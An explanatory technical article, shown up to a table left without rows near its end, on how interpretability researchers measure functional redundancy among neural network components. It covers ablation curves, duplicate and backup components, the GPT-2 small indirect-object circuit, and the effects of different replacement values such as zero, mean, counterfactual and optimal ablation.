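# Measuring functional redundancy among the components of a neural network

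## What does it mean for components to be redundant?

A neural network is a program that transforms numbers through many small parts, whose settings are learned from examples. Parts are functionally redundant when the network can work without one of them because others do, or could do, the same job. An aircraft that can fly on one of its two engines has this kind of redundancy. Redundancy is harder to see in a neural network because nobody assigned its parts their roles or labeled them.

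Researchers run into redundancy early in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A standard experiment is to disable one component and see what gets worse. If another component compensates, nothing gets worse, and the disabled component seems to do nothing even though it matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) concludes that methods of this kind probably miss more causes than researchers expect. Redundancy also makes it harder to tell whether a behaviour comes from a few components or a great many, because different measures of redundancy can give different answers for the same network.

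### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each token position then passes through a series of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that later work has largely adopted. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream.

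Two kinds of component write to it: attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one token spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it (it "attends" to those with high weights), reads information from them and writes the result at its own position. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. MLP blocks, which each contain many neurons, transform the information at one position at a time. Anything an experimenter can intervene on separately can count as a component, including a head, an MLP block, a neuron or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that researchers extract with a separate training procedure).

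The additive design allows a lot of redundancy. Two heads can write nearly the same vector, and a later component reads only the sum, not each head's separate contribution. A head's output also stays in the stream unless a later component removes it.

### Logits, logit difference and KL divergence

After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "Mary" is 3.5 higher than the logit for "John", then "Mary" is *e*^3.5, or about 33, times as probable. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives this conversion for a task described below.

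That gap, the logit difference, is the most common score in this field. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it because a component's contribution to the residual stream has an almost linear effect on the logits. The effect on probabilities is less even. In their example, raising one logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started.

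KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the whole output instead of two chosen tokens. Let P be the probabilities from the intact network and Q the probabilities after an intervention. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln[P(t)/Q(t)],

where the sum runs over every token t. It is zero only when P and Q are identical. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "him", with logits 3, 0 and 2. Suppose an intervention lowers both names by 1, to 2 and −1. The logit difference between the names is 3 before and 3 after. But the probability of "Mary" has dropped from 71% to 49%, "him" has caught up with it, and the KL divergence is 0.11. Neither number is wrong; one of them ignores anything that moves both names together.

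### Ablation and damage

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that does not carry its usual information about the input, then running the rest of the network. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input, and the choice can change the result. Later components compute their outputs from the altered residual stream, so those outputs may change in response.

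Write E(S) for the damage from ablating a set S of components:

E(S) = performance of the intact network − performance with every member of S ablated.

*ObserverBench* (2026) measures damage this way for each prompt, using the logit difference as the performance score. E({A}) is the single effect of A, the damage when everything else stays intact, and E({A, B}) is the joint effect of A and B. A single effect is sometimes negative, which means that the network does better without the component.

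### Four relations that share a name

Researchers use "redundant" for at least four relations, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

Duplicate components do the same work at the same time in the intact network, and either would be enough alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house hit by a grease fire and a lightning strike at once, when either would have burned it down. Exact duplicates may be rare. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) thought it unlikely that training would favour perfectly redundant modules, but more likely that modules would look redundant on a narrow slice of the training data. Mueller gives a hypothetical case in which one neuron detects geography terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a component that predicts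 names of countries. The two neurons are interchangeable only on a narrow enough set of questions.

A backup component is inactive or weak in the intact network and takes over when another component is removed. This is preemption, as when Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock would have.

Components can also be redundant when many of them each contribute weakly to the same behaviour. The behaviour survives the loss of one because the rest are enough, but unlike a duplicate, no single component could produce it alone. Mueller thinks that when an effect in a neural network has several causes, they will often add up in this way, each with a measurable share that a sensitive enough score could detect. Mueller also reports that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous, truly interchangeable causes in a large language model, although examples of backups were already known.

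Two components share information if an observer could read the same fact about the input from either one. Researchers can establish this without ablation, but it doesn't show whether both components affect the network's output, since later components may use only one copy of the information.

The literature uses the term more loosely than this. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) defines two kinds of redundancy for attention heads in models that take images as well as text. A head is causally redundant if replacing its output barely changes the combined output of the attention heads, and informationally redundant if its information content hardly changes when image or text tokens come in. Both definitions pick out heads that contribute little, which is different from heads whose contribution others could supply.

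Biologists also distinguish redundancy from degeneracy. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, reserve "redundancy" for identical elements with the same function and use "degeneracy" for structurally different elements that can perform the same function. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* lists "functional redundancy" as another name for degeneracy. Under the 1999 definitions, nearly all redundancy in a trained transformer is degeneracy, because its heads do not have identical weights.

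### Three example networks

Mueller recommended that researchers build toy models with overdetermination and preemption designed in, to check methods against a known answer. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a similar synthetic network with separate roles for critical components, redundant pairs, replaceable components, synergistic pairs and peripheral components. Three much smaller networks are enough to distinguish duplicates, backups and weak contributions. Each takes an input x, either yes (1) or no (0), and should return it unchanged.

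| Network | Rule | Intact, x = yes | One component ablated, x = yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine voters | Each voter copies x and writes 2 for yes, 0 for no; the output is yes if the total exceeds 9 | Total 18: yes | Total 16: yes |
| Duplicate pair | A = x, B = x; the output is A OR B | A = 1, B = 1: yes | Without A, B = 1: yes. Without B, A = 1: yes |
| Main and backup | A = x, B = x AND NOT A; the output is A OR B | A = 1, B = 0: yes | Without A, B switches to 1: yes. Without B, A = 1: yes |

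The replacement value here is zero. When x is no, every component already outputs zero, so ablation changes nothing. (A replacement value of 1 would make the duplicate pair and the main and backup answer wrongly when x is no.) Performance is the share of the two inputs that the network gets right. All three networks score 1 when intact and still score 1 after losing any one component, so E is zero for each of their thirteen components.

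Removing a single component has zero effect in each case, but for different reasons. With the nine voters, the remaining eight still clear the threshold. In the duplicate pair, the surviving component was already producing the full answer, so it continues unchanged. In the main and backup pair, B computes its output after A and turns on when A's output is zero, so it compensates for A's removal. Removing B has no effect because B was already off.

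A neuron with no connection to the output would also score zero. More generally, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can match in activation, in the output's sensitivity to them and in single effect, so no score that uses only those three quantities from the intact network can tell the two apart.

Diffuse causation means that many components produce a behaviour and none of them has a large effect of its own. The nine voters fit this definition, since each supplies a ninth of the total and none could decide the outcome alone. In the duplicate pair, each component is a complete cause of the answer, so it would be misleading to call the causation "diffuse" just because there are two causes. The same would be true of a hundred duplicates, since each would still be a complete cause. In the main and backup,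 A alone produces the "yes" of the intact network. "Diffuse" could at most mean that two components are able to produce the answer, although only one does all the work at any given moment. Inferring diffuse causation from a row of zeros is therefore right for the nine voters but wrong for the other two networks.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Real networks don't come with a rule table. The closest thing to one in this literature is an account of how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, performs a single task. The model is tiny by current standards. It has 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). Researchers keep returning to the model because they can compare a new method's results with the existing account.

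The task is indirect object identification (IOI). An example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model's logit difference between the right name and the repeated one averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. With different prompts, *From Correlation to Cause* reports a baseline of 3.73, and Gong and colleagues report 2.57. A drop in logit difference is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline.

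To find the components responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They replaced one head's output with its output on a matching sentence about three unrelated names, let the change affect the logits only through the direct path, and recorded the shift in logit difference. They then used the same method to find which heads fed into the ones they had found. This gave them a circuit, a subset of the network responsible for the behaviour, made up of 26 heads in seven classes. The usual notation 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

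| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
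| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Heads 0 and 7 of layer 9; heads 1, 2, 6 and 10 of layer 10; heads 2 and 9 of layer 11 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone, then push for "Mary" |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, "John". These heads pass on a signal with two parts, the position of the first "John" and the identity of the name. When Wang and colleagues inverted the identity part, so that it pointed to the wrong name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 and still favoured "Mary". When they inverted the position part instead, it fell to −0.99, in favour of "John". The two parts carry overlapping evidence for the same conclusion, but the position part has a larger effect.

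The negative name movers lower the score on the task that the circuit performs. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which limits the loss when they are wrong. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes the heads as doing copy suppression, which means they suppress names that earlier components have already begun to copy.

This circuit contains most of the relations that are called redundancy. Duplicate-token and induction heads share information, since both groups write the position of the first "John", though they obtain it by different mechanisms. The three name movers act at the same time, and their contributions add in the logits. The backups relate to the name movers roughly as B relates to A in the main and backup case, though far less neatly. Only four of the eight backups closely resemble name movers. Of the other four, two attend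 equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John".

The circuit is an incomplete ground truth. Its 26 heads keep 87% of the logit difference when every other head is ablated, and the account doesn't explain the MLP blocks. The list of eight backup heads that a method is expected to recover is also partly a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues counted a head as a backup if it belonged to no other class and its effect exceeded 2% after the name movers were removed, a threshold they called arbitrary.

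## What do ablation curves show about redundancy?

Removing one component at a time cannot tell the three example networks apart, so the next step is to remove more of them. An ablation curve plots performance against the number of components removed. A slow fall in performance can have causes other than redundancy, though researchers often take it as a sign of redundancy. The same network can also give a slow curve or a fast one, depending on which components the experimenter removes first and how they score the result.

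### Building a curve

The experimenter chooses a set of *n* components, a replacement value, a performance measure and an order of removal. Call the first *k* components in that order S_k. The curve is then

P(k) = P(0) − E(S_k), for k = 0, 1, …, n.

Removals accumulate, so a component that goes at step 3 is still missing at step 10.

Experimenters can remove components in random order, usually averaging over several such orders. They can also score each component once, in the intact network, and remove them in order of score. In a greedy order, they score the remaining components again after every removal and next remove whichever one now does the least damage. Ranked and greedy orders differ when there are duplicates. Suppose A and B are duplicates and C makes a small contribution of its own. A ranking by single effect puts A and B first because both score zero, so the network fails at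 the second removal. A greedy experimenter removes A, finds that B has become essential, and removes C next.

Even a greedy order can miss the best set, and checking every set is rarely possible. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so it has about 2 × 10^43 subsets of heads. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) note in *Frivolous Units* that finding the largest set of units whose removal leaves a given share of outputs unchanged is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) looks for small sets of neurons that a language model cannot do without. Instead of checking every set, it removes neurons in order of importance until the damage passes a threshold.

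The usual summary is the area under the curve, which is its average height:

area = (1/n) · Σ [P(k−1) + P(k)]/2, summed over k = 1 to n.

If the intact network scores 1, an area under the ablation curve near 1 means that performance held up until almost all components were removed, and a straight decline to zero gives an area of 0.5. Another summary is the share of components removed by the time performance has fallen halfway to a stated floor. On a yes-or-no task, guessing scores 50%, so the halfway point for a perfect network is 75%. Neither number preserves the shape of the curve. For example, a network that immediately drops to half its original performance and stays there has about the same area as one that declines steadily to zero.

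### The nine voters on two scales

Suppose each removed voter's output is replaced with its mean over the two inputs, which is 1. With *k* of the nine voters removed, the total is 18 − k when x is yes and k when x is no. The network still answers yes only if the total exceeds 9. The margin is the difference between the two totals.

| Voters removed | Total, x = yes | Total, x = no | Accuracy | Margin |
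|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| 1 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 0 |

Accuracy stays perfect until the last voter is removed, after which the network outputs no for every input. The margin falls by 2, a ninth of its starting value, with each removal. The area under the accuracy curve is 0.97, and the area under the margin curve, scaled to start at 1, is 0.5.

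Judged by accuracy, any eight of the nine voters are dispensable and the network looks fully redundant. Judged by margin, every voter supplies exactly a ninth and the contributions simply add. Both descriptions are correct. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold the total falls, so it cannot register the loss of the first eight ninths of the margin. (With zero as the replacement value, accuracy would drop at the fifth removal instead of the ninth, while the margin would follow the same line.)

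How the results are averaged over inputs can have a similar effect. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines a mixture-of-experts language model, in which each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. The experiment removed the active experts one after another, starting with the most heavily weighted, at 500 token positions. Removing five experts from the last layer raised the mean loss (the negative log probability of the correct next token) by 0.354, compared with at most 0.080 in the other layers tested. Yet when seven were removed, the median rise was below 0.02 in every layer, including the last. The damage was concentrated in a minority of tokens, and the 95th percentile of the rise in the last layer was 2.6. The last layer would therefore seem far less redundant on a curve of means than on a curve of medians.

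### Random removal and memorisation

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues used random-order curves to compare networks that had memorised their training data with networks that had learned a pattern in it. To force memorisation, they shuffled some of the labels in three sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. They set removed units to zero, averaged over ten random orders and measured accuracy on the training images, because a network cannot generalise from shuffled labels. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals, although those with a larger share of shuffled labels did not always lose it sooner than those with a smaller share.

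They then trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, networks with a larger area under the ablation curve tended to have a smaller generalisation error. The networks fell into separate clusters, which may reflect the training procedure, but the relationship also held within clusters. In another 192 CIFAR-10 networks with varied training settings, the rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914.

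So the area under the curve carries information about a network, but it is less clear whether it measures redundancy. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes more capacity, so a memorising network uses more of its units and a random removal is more likely to affect an important one. If so, the better networks have flatter curves because they have spare units, and no unit needs to have a copy.

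They suggest that a memorising network could withstand dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step, by copying information into just enough units to survive the usual losses. When they trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, accuracy barely fell until the share of units removed reached the rate used in training. After that, accuracy fell much faster in networks trained on random labels than in those trained on true labels. Copying would produce this pattern, but the curves are indirect evidence because they don't identify which units hold the copies.

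### Ranked removal

Ablating components in ranked order tests whether the property used to rank them predicts their importance. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked neurons by properties including the mutual information between a neuron's output and the image's class, which is the number of bits by which knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the class. They used small fully connected networks and averaged each result over 35 or 50 training runs.

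When they ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together and removed the least informative first, accuracy fell faster than under random removal. Informative neurons therefore seemed to matter less than uninformative ones. When they ranked each layer separately, the result generally reversed, and removing the least informative neurons did less harm than removing random ones. The reason is that first-layer neurons carry little information about the class individually, but the second layer builds on them. The whole-network ranking was mostly removing the first layer. Amjad and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. (Later work also removes components in order of synergy.)

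Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied ranked removal to attention heads. They tested an English-to-French translation model and BERT, a 2018 language model that they trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first removed heads one at a time. In the part of the translation model that reads the English sentence, removing a head significantly changed the translation score for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for half of those the score improved.

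They then ranked all the model's heads by how sensitive its loss was to a small change in the strength of each head's output, and removed them 10% at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked. Performance held until 20% of the heads were gone from the translation model and 40% from BERT, then dropped sharply. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave worse results. Because the ranking is meant to preserve performance for as long as possible, 20% and 40% are the shares that can be removed when the heads are chosen reasonably well, and removing the same number at random could do more harm.

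Redundancy also differs between kinds of head, which the whole-model curve doesn't show. The translation model became useless once more than 60% of the heads connecting the French output to the English input were removed. With only a fifth of the heads of either other kind left, it still scored around 30, compared with 36 when intact. The curve's flat start develops during training. In a smaller German–English model, removing heads after the first two passes through the data lowered performance in proportion to the share removed. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85–90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

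### How much the order matters

The last layer of ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, has only 12 heads, so an exhaustive search is possible. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried every way of keeping 3, 6 or 9 of the heads for each of 448 images. They compared the best subset with the one kept by a sensitivity ranking like Michel's, using the KL divergence from the intact network's output. The intact network's accuracy was 81.9%.

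| Heads kept | KL, best subset | KL, importance ranking | Accuracy, best subset | Accuracy, importance ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 82.4% | 81.5% |
| 9 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 81.7% | 81.0% |

With three heads left, keeping the top-ranked heads changes the output 2.6 times as much as keeping the best subset. A researcher who had only the ranked curve would underestimate how much of the layer the network can do without. The two choices differ in accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, or four images out of 448.

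The comparison favours the search because Chen and colleagues chose the best subset for each image after seeing the results, and the lowest of 220 values will look good even if luck plays a part. No fixed order of removal could be expected to reach 0.081. Hindsight doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because a predictor they trained to choose three heads using only the layer's input reached 0.119.

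The gap between a ranked order and a random one can be much wider. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 language model. Removing them cut performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 41%. Removing five random heads cut it by about 6%, with a standard deviation also of about 6%. Random removal alone would have made the model's mathematical ability seem spread far more widely across its heads than it is.

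A ranking of components can also have little to do with the behaviour under test. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. The task was to predict which genes respond when biologists suppress another gene. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking of the genes scores 1, and the intact model scored 0.704. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links between genes, then zeroed the top 5, 10, 20 and 50. None of these removals changed the score significantly, and it was still 0.701 with 50 heads zeroed. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop.

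Kendiukhov attributes the flat curve to redundancy spread across the network, but the curve can't establish this, because heads whose attention resembles known biology may be irrelevant to this score. The random comparison is also unstable. Ablating 50 random heads did no significant harm, and neither did ablating two of the three random sets in an earlier run.

The score may also be insensitive to some of the ablations. The baseline of 0.704 equals the figure Kendiukhov reports for predictions taken from attention in layer 13, and zeroing every head in layer 14 left it exactly unchanged. If the score does come from layer 13, no ablation in a later layer could affect it. Kendiukhov confirmed that the interventions changed the model's internal state and its logits, but logits come after layer 13, so this check doesn't rule the problem out.

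A random baseline therefore needs several draws, and their spread matters as well as their average. It should also take heads from the same layers as the ranked set, for the reason Amjad and colleagues found. Published baselines don't always do this. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares its rankings with five random orders and notes that these match the number of heads removed but not their distribution over layers.

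### What a flat start can mean

A curve may start flat because the first components removed have duplicates, because backups take over for them, or because they were doing nothing. To show how alike these cases look, we add a fourth example network, in which A copies x and alone determines the output, while B always outputs zero. The table gives accuracy with no components, one and two removed, where each removed component's output is replaced with zero.

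| Network | Accuracy, A removed first | Accuracy, B removed first | B's output when x = yes, before and after removing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pair | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, then 1 |
| Main and backup | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0, then 1 |
| Worker and idle | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0, then 0 |

If B is removed first, all three curves are identical. Reversing the order reveals the idle component. In a larger network, the equivalent control is to remove components in many random orders and examine each run separately. If one of 100 components is vital and the rest are idle, then after ten random removals, accuracy on a yes-or-no task is still 1 in nine runs out of ten and has dropped to 0.5 in the others. The average is 0.95, which can be mistaken for robustness.

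Another way to find idle components is to measure the size of their outputs. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for 14 language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. On each input, they zeroed the heads that looked inactive and compared the result with zeroing heads at random. In most models, the most reliable sign of inactivity was an output small relative to those of other heads in the same layer. On average, more than 12% of heads were inactive on a given input, and removing them kept accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the intact model's. Inactive heads can make an ablation curve start flat even if no two heads do the same job. Which heads are inactive varies by input, so a head that is idle on one text may be needed on another.

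A component with a large output can still be irrelevant, because later components may not use that output. A more direct test compares how many components must be removed to disable a layer with how many are enough to run it. Amjad and colleagues did this in a CIFAR-10 network. In the third hidden layer, removing the roughly 70 active neurons left the network unable to classify, while removing all the others had a negligible effect, so the spare neurons in that layer were idle. In the fourth layer, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons to disable the network, yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance. This is good evidence that active neurons could substitute for one another, which the flat start of a single ablation curve could not have provided.

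A steep curve doesn't rule out redundancy either, at least in the sense of shared information. Casper and colleagues call a unit prunable if removing it leaves the output nearly unchanged, and redundant if its activity is a linear combination of other units' activity. They show by construction that a network can have either property without the other. For example, suppose two units carry the same value *u* and the output is 5.5*u* − 4.5*u*, which equals *u*. The units are redundant, but removing one changes the output to −4.5*u* or 5.5*u*. An experimenter who removed units without readjusting the weights would conclude that both were indispensable.

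Robustness to ablation and correlation between units also didn't always increase together in trained networks. Casper and colleagues compared image classifiers that differed only in width and in the method for setting their starting weights. With one method, wider networks withstood random ablation much better than narrow ones. With the other, greater width improved robustness much less but made the units more strongly correlated.

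Duplicates and backups remain the hardest pair to tell apart. Both networks in the table give the same accuracy whatever the order of removal, so accuracy curves can't distinguish them. An experimenter has to record the surviving components' outputs again after each removal, as in the table's last column.

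## What should replace a component's output when it is ablated?

Most ablations of the example networks so far have replaced outputs with zero, which gave identical curves for the duplicate-pair network and the main-and-backup network. Other replacement values distinguish the two. The same set of components can also look dispensable or decisive depending on the replacement value.

### Six replacement values

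Let a(x) be a component's normal output on input x, M(x) the intact network's output, and M(x, r) the network's output when r replaces a(x). Let X and X′ be independent random draws from the test inputs, and let π(x) be a version of x in which the experimenter has changed the fact that the task depends on. The loss L measures how far M(x, r) is from M(x), using, for example, the KL divergence.

| Ablation | Replacement value r | Question it answers |
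|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component writes nothing at all? |
| Mean | average of a(X′) | What happens if its output stops varying with the input? |
| Resample | a(X′) | What happens if it reports on an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)) | What depends on the one fact that differs between x and π(x)? |
| Counterfactual mean | average of a(π(X′)) | What happens if it writes its typical output for altered inputs? |
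| Optimal | the constant r* that minimises the average of L(M(X, r), M(X)) | How well could the rest of the network do without information from it? |

All six methods replace the component's output with a foreign value during a run on the original input x. Researchers call this noising, and the reverse experiment denoising. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the optimal constant and compared it with the other five. They call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of x and so carries no information about it. Of the six, only counterfactual ablation is not total. In the IOI task, π(x) replaces the names in the sentence with three unrelated ones but keeps the other words, so a(π(x)) still carries information about the wording of x.

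Adding random noise to a(x) also ablates it only partially, because some of the original signal remains. Li and Janson ablated the subject of factual prompts, such as "Eiffel Tower", in GPT-2 XL. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise reduced this to 12.3%, and substituting a constant reduced it to 8.7%.

Replacing a component's output with its mean can still leak information about the prompt. Experimenters often compute a separate mean for each token position, and if only one test prompt is long enough to have a twentieth token, the mean at that position is that prompt's own value. Li and Janson avoided this by computing a single mean across the late positions.

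Counterfactual inputs also come in two kinds, which can give very different results. The three-name sentences have no right answer, so they are close to neutral. Other experiments use an altered input with a different right answer, so the replacement pushes the network towards a specific wrong answer.

### Five of the nine voters

Each of the nine voters outputs 2 for yes and 0 for no, and the network outputs yes if the total exceeds 9. Suppose yes and no are equally common and an experimenter replaces the outputs of five voters. The four intact voters contribute 8 when x is yes and 0 when x is no. A donor is the input that supplies a replacement value.

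| Replacement for the five voters | Total, x = yes | Total, x = no | Share of answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (1 each) | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Zero | 8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Counterfactual (the opposite vote) | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Resample, one donor for all five | 18 or 8 | 10 or 0 | 1/2 |
| Resample, five independent donors | 8 to 18 | 0 to 10 | 1/32 |

With a single donor, the five replaced votes all agree. Half the time they contradict x and outvote the other four, which flips the answer. With independent donors, the answer flips only if all five replaced votes contradict x, which has probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The optimal constant does no damage, since any value above 0.2 and up to 1.8 preserves both answers.

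The network is the same in every row. When mean ablation makes five of the nine voters abstain, the other four are enough to give the right answer. Under counterfactual ablation, the five replaced voters overrule the other four. With only four voters replaced, none of these methods flips any answer, so an ablation curve with counterfactual values would fall from always right to always wrong when the fifth voter is replaced.

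### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson explain such differences by distinguishing two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about x, while spoofing inserts false information. Spoofing may cause the network to treat x as a different input, or the inserted value may contradict what the remaining components carry, which puts the network in a state that did not occur in training.

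Their example has two inputs, two labels and one component that the network relies on entirely. The intact network gives the right label a probability of 1. A sensible response to losing the component's information would be to give each label a probability of 0.5, which is a KL divergence of ln 2 (about 0.69) from the intact output. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, which removes the same information, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite.

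The same is true of the voters. Every total ablation in the table deletes the same five votes. Replacing the votes with their mean flips no outputs, so the flips under the other total ablations must come from spoofing rather than from the loss of the votes. In this network, a zero counts as a vote for no, not as missing information.

### Why no total ablation does less damage than the optimal constant

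Let g(r) be the average loss when the constant r replaces the component's output on every input:

g(r) = average over X of L(M(X, r), M(X)).

In Li and Janson's proof, the optimal constant r* minimises g by definition, and its damage is g(r*). Any total ablation draws a replacement R, which may be random but is independent of X.

1. The damage is the average of L(M(X, R), M(X)) over both X and R. Hold R fixed at some value r and average over X first. Since R is independent of X, learning that R = r does not change which inputs are likely, so this inner average is simply g(r).
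2. Averaging over R as well, the total damage is the average of g(R).
3. Every value of g(R) is at least g(r*), because r* minimises g. An average of numbers that are all at least g(r*) cannot be smaller than g(r*).

The argument also works for a set of components if r is a list of constants, one per component. In the voter table, five independent donors produce 32 equally likely patterns of votes. Thirty patterns flip no answers, and the other two (all yes and all no) each flip half of the answers. The average of g is therefore 2/32 × 1/2 = 1/32, as in the table, and the minimum is 0.

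The first step of the proof requires the replacement to be independent of x, so the proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation. A replacement that depends on x could do less damage than any constant. In the extreme case, replacing a(x) with itself would do no damage.

Any damage from a total ablation beyond g(r*) must come from spoofing, since r* removes just as much information and does less harm. But g(r*) may also include some spoofing. If a component always writes strong, exact signals, there may be no neutral value that the rest of the network would treat as "unknown", and g(r*) then overestimates the harm from deletion.

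The mean is the optimal constant in the special case where the loss is squared distance and later computation is linear in the component's output, with coefficients that don't depend on that output. The problem then reduces to approximating a varying quantity with a constant, and the mean minimises the squared error. Most of a transformer is far from linear, so Li and Janson start at the mean and use gradient descent to search for a better constant.

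### Measured damage on the IOI task

Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small in turn on IOI prompts. They measured damage as the KL divergence from the intact model's output, so any change counts as damage, even one that improves the answers.

| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual damage |
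|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation does nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, which substitutes the best constant, so at least eight ninths of the zero-ablation score is due to spoofing. For mean ablation, the share is at least two thirds. Counterfactual and optimal ablation do similar damage to the median component, but their average damage differs by a factor of eight. The large gaps must therefore come from a minority of components that do a lot of harm when their outputs carry the wrong names.

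The rank correlations measure how closely the methods agree on which components matter most. Mean, resample and counterfactual-mean ablation agree with counterfactual ablation about equally well, and zero ablation agrees much less. Li and Janson chose counterfactual ablation as the reference because it changes so few tokens that it seldom creates contradictions. That is a reason to trust it more than the other older methods, but a high correlation with it doesn't prove that a method is right.

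Some of the resampling damage comes from how the prompts are built. IOI sentences follow different templates, so a donor sentence may have a verb where the original has a name, and the replacement then brings in information about the wrong word. Resampling does relatively little damage in the Greater-Than task, where all the prompts share one template and the model completes sentences like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Counterfactual inputs also need tokens that line up with the original's, which is not always possible. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word by one position.

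### How spoofing hides redundancy and imitates it

Replacing a component's output with counterfactual values can tell apart small networks that zero ablation could not. The table gives the share of answers that flip when only A or only B is replaced.

| Network | Zero: A, B | Counterfactual: A, B |
|---|---|---|
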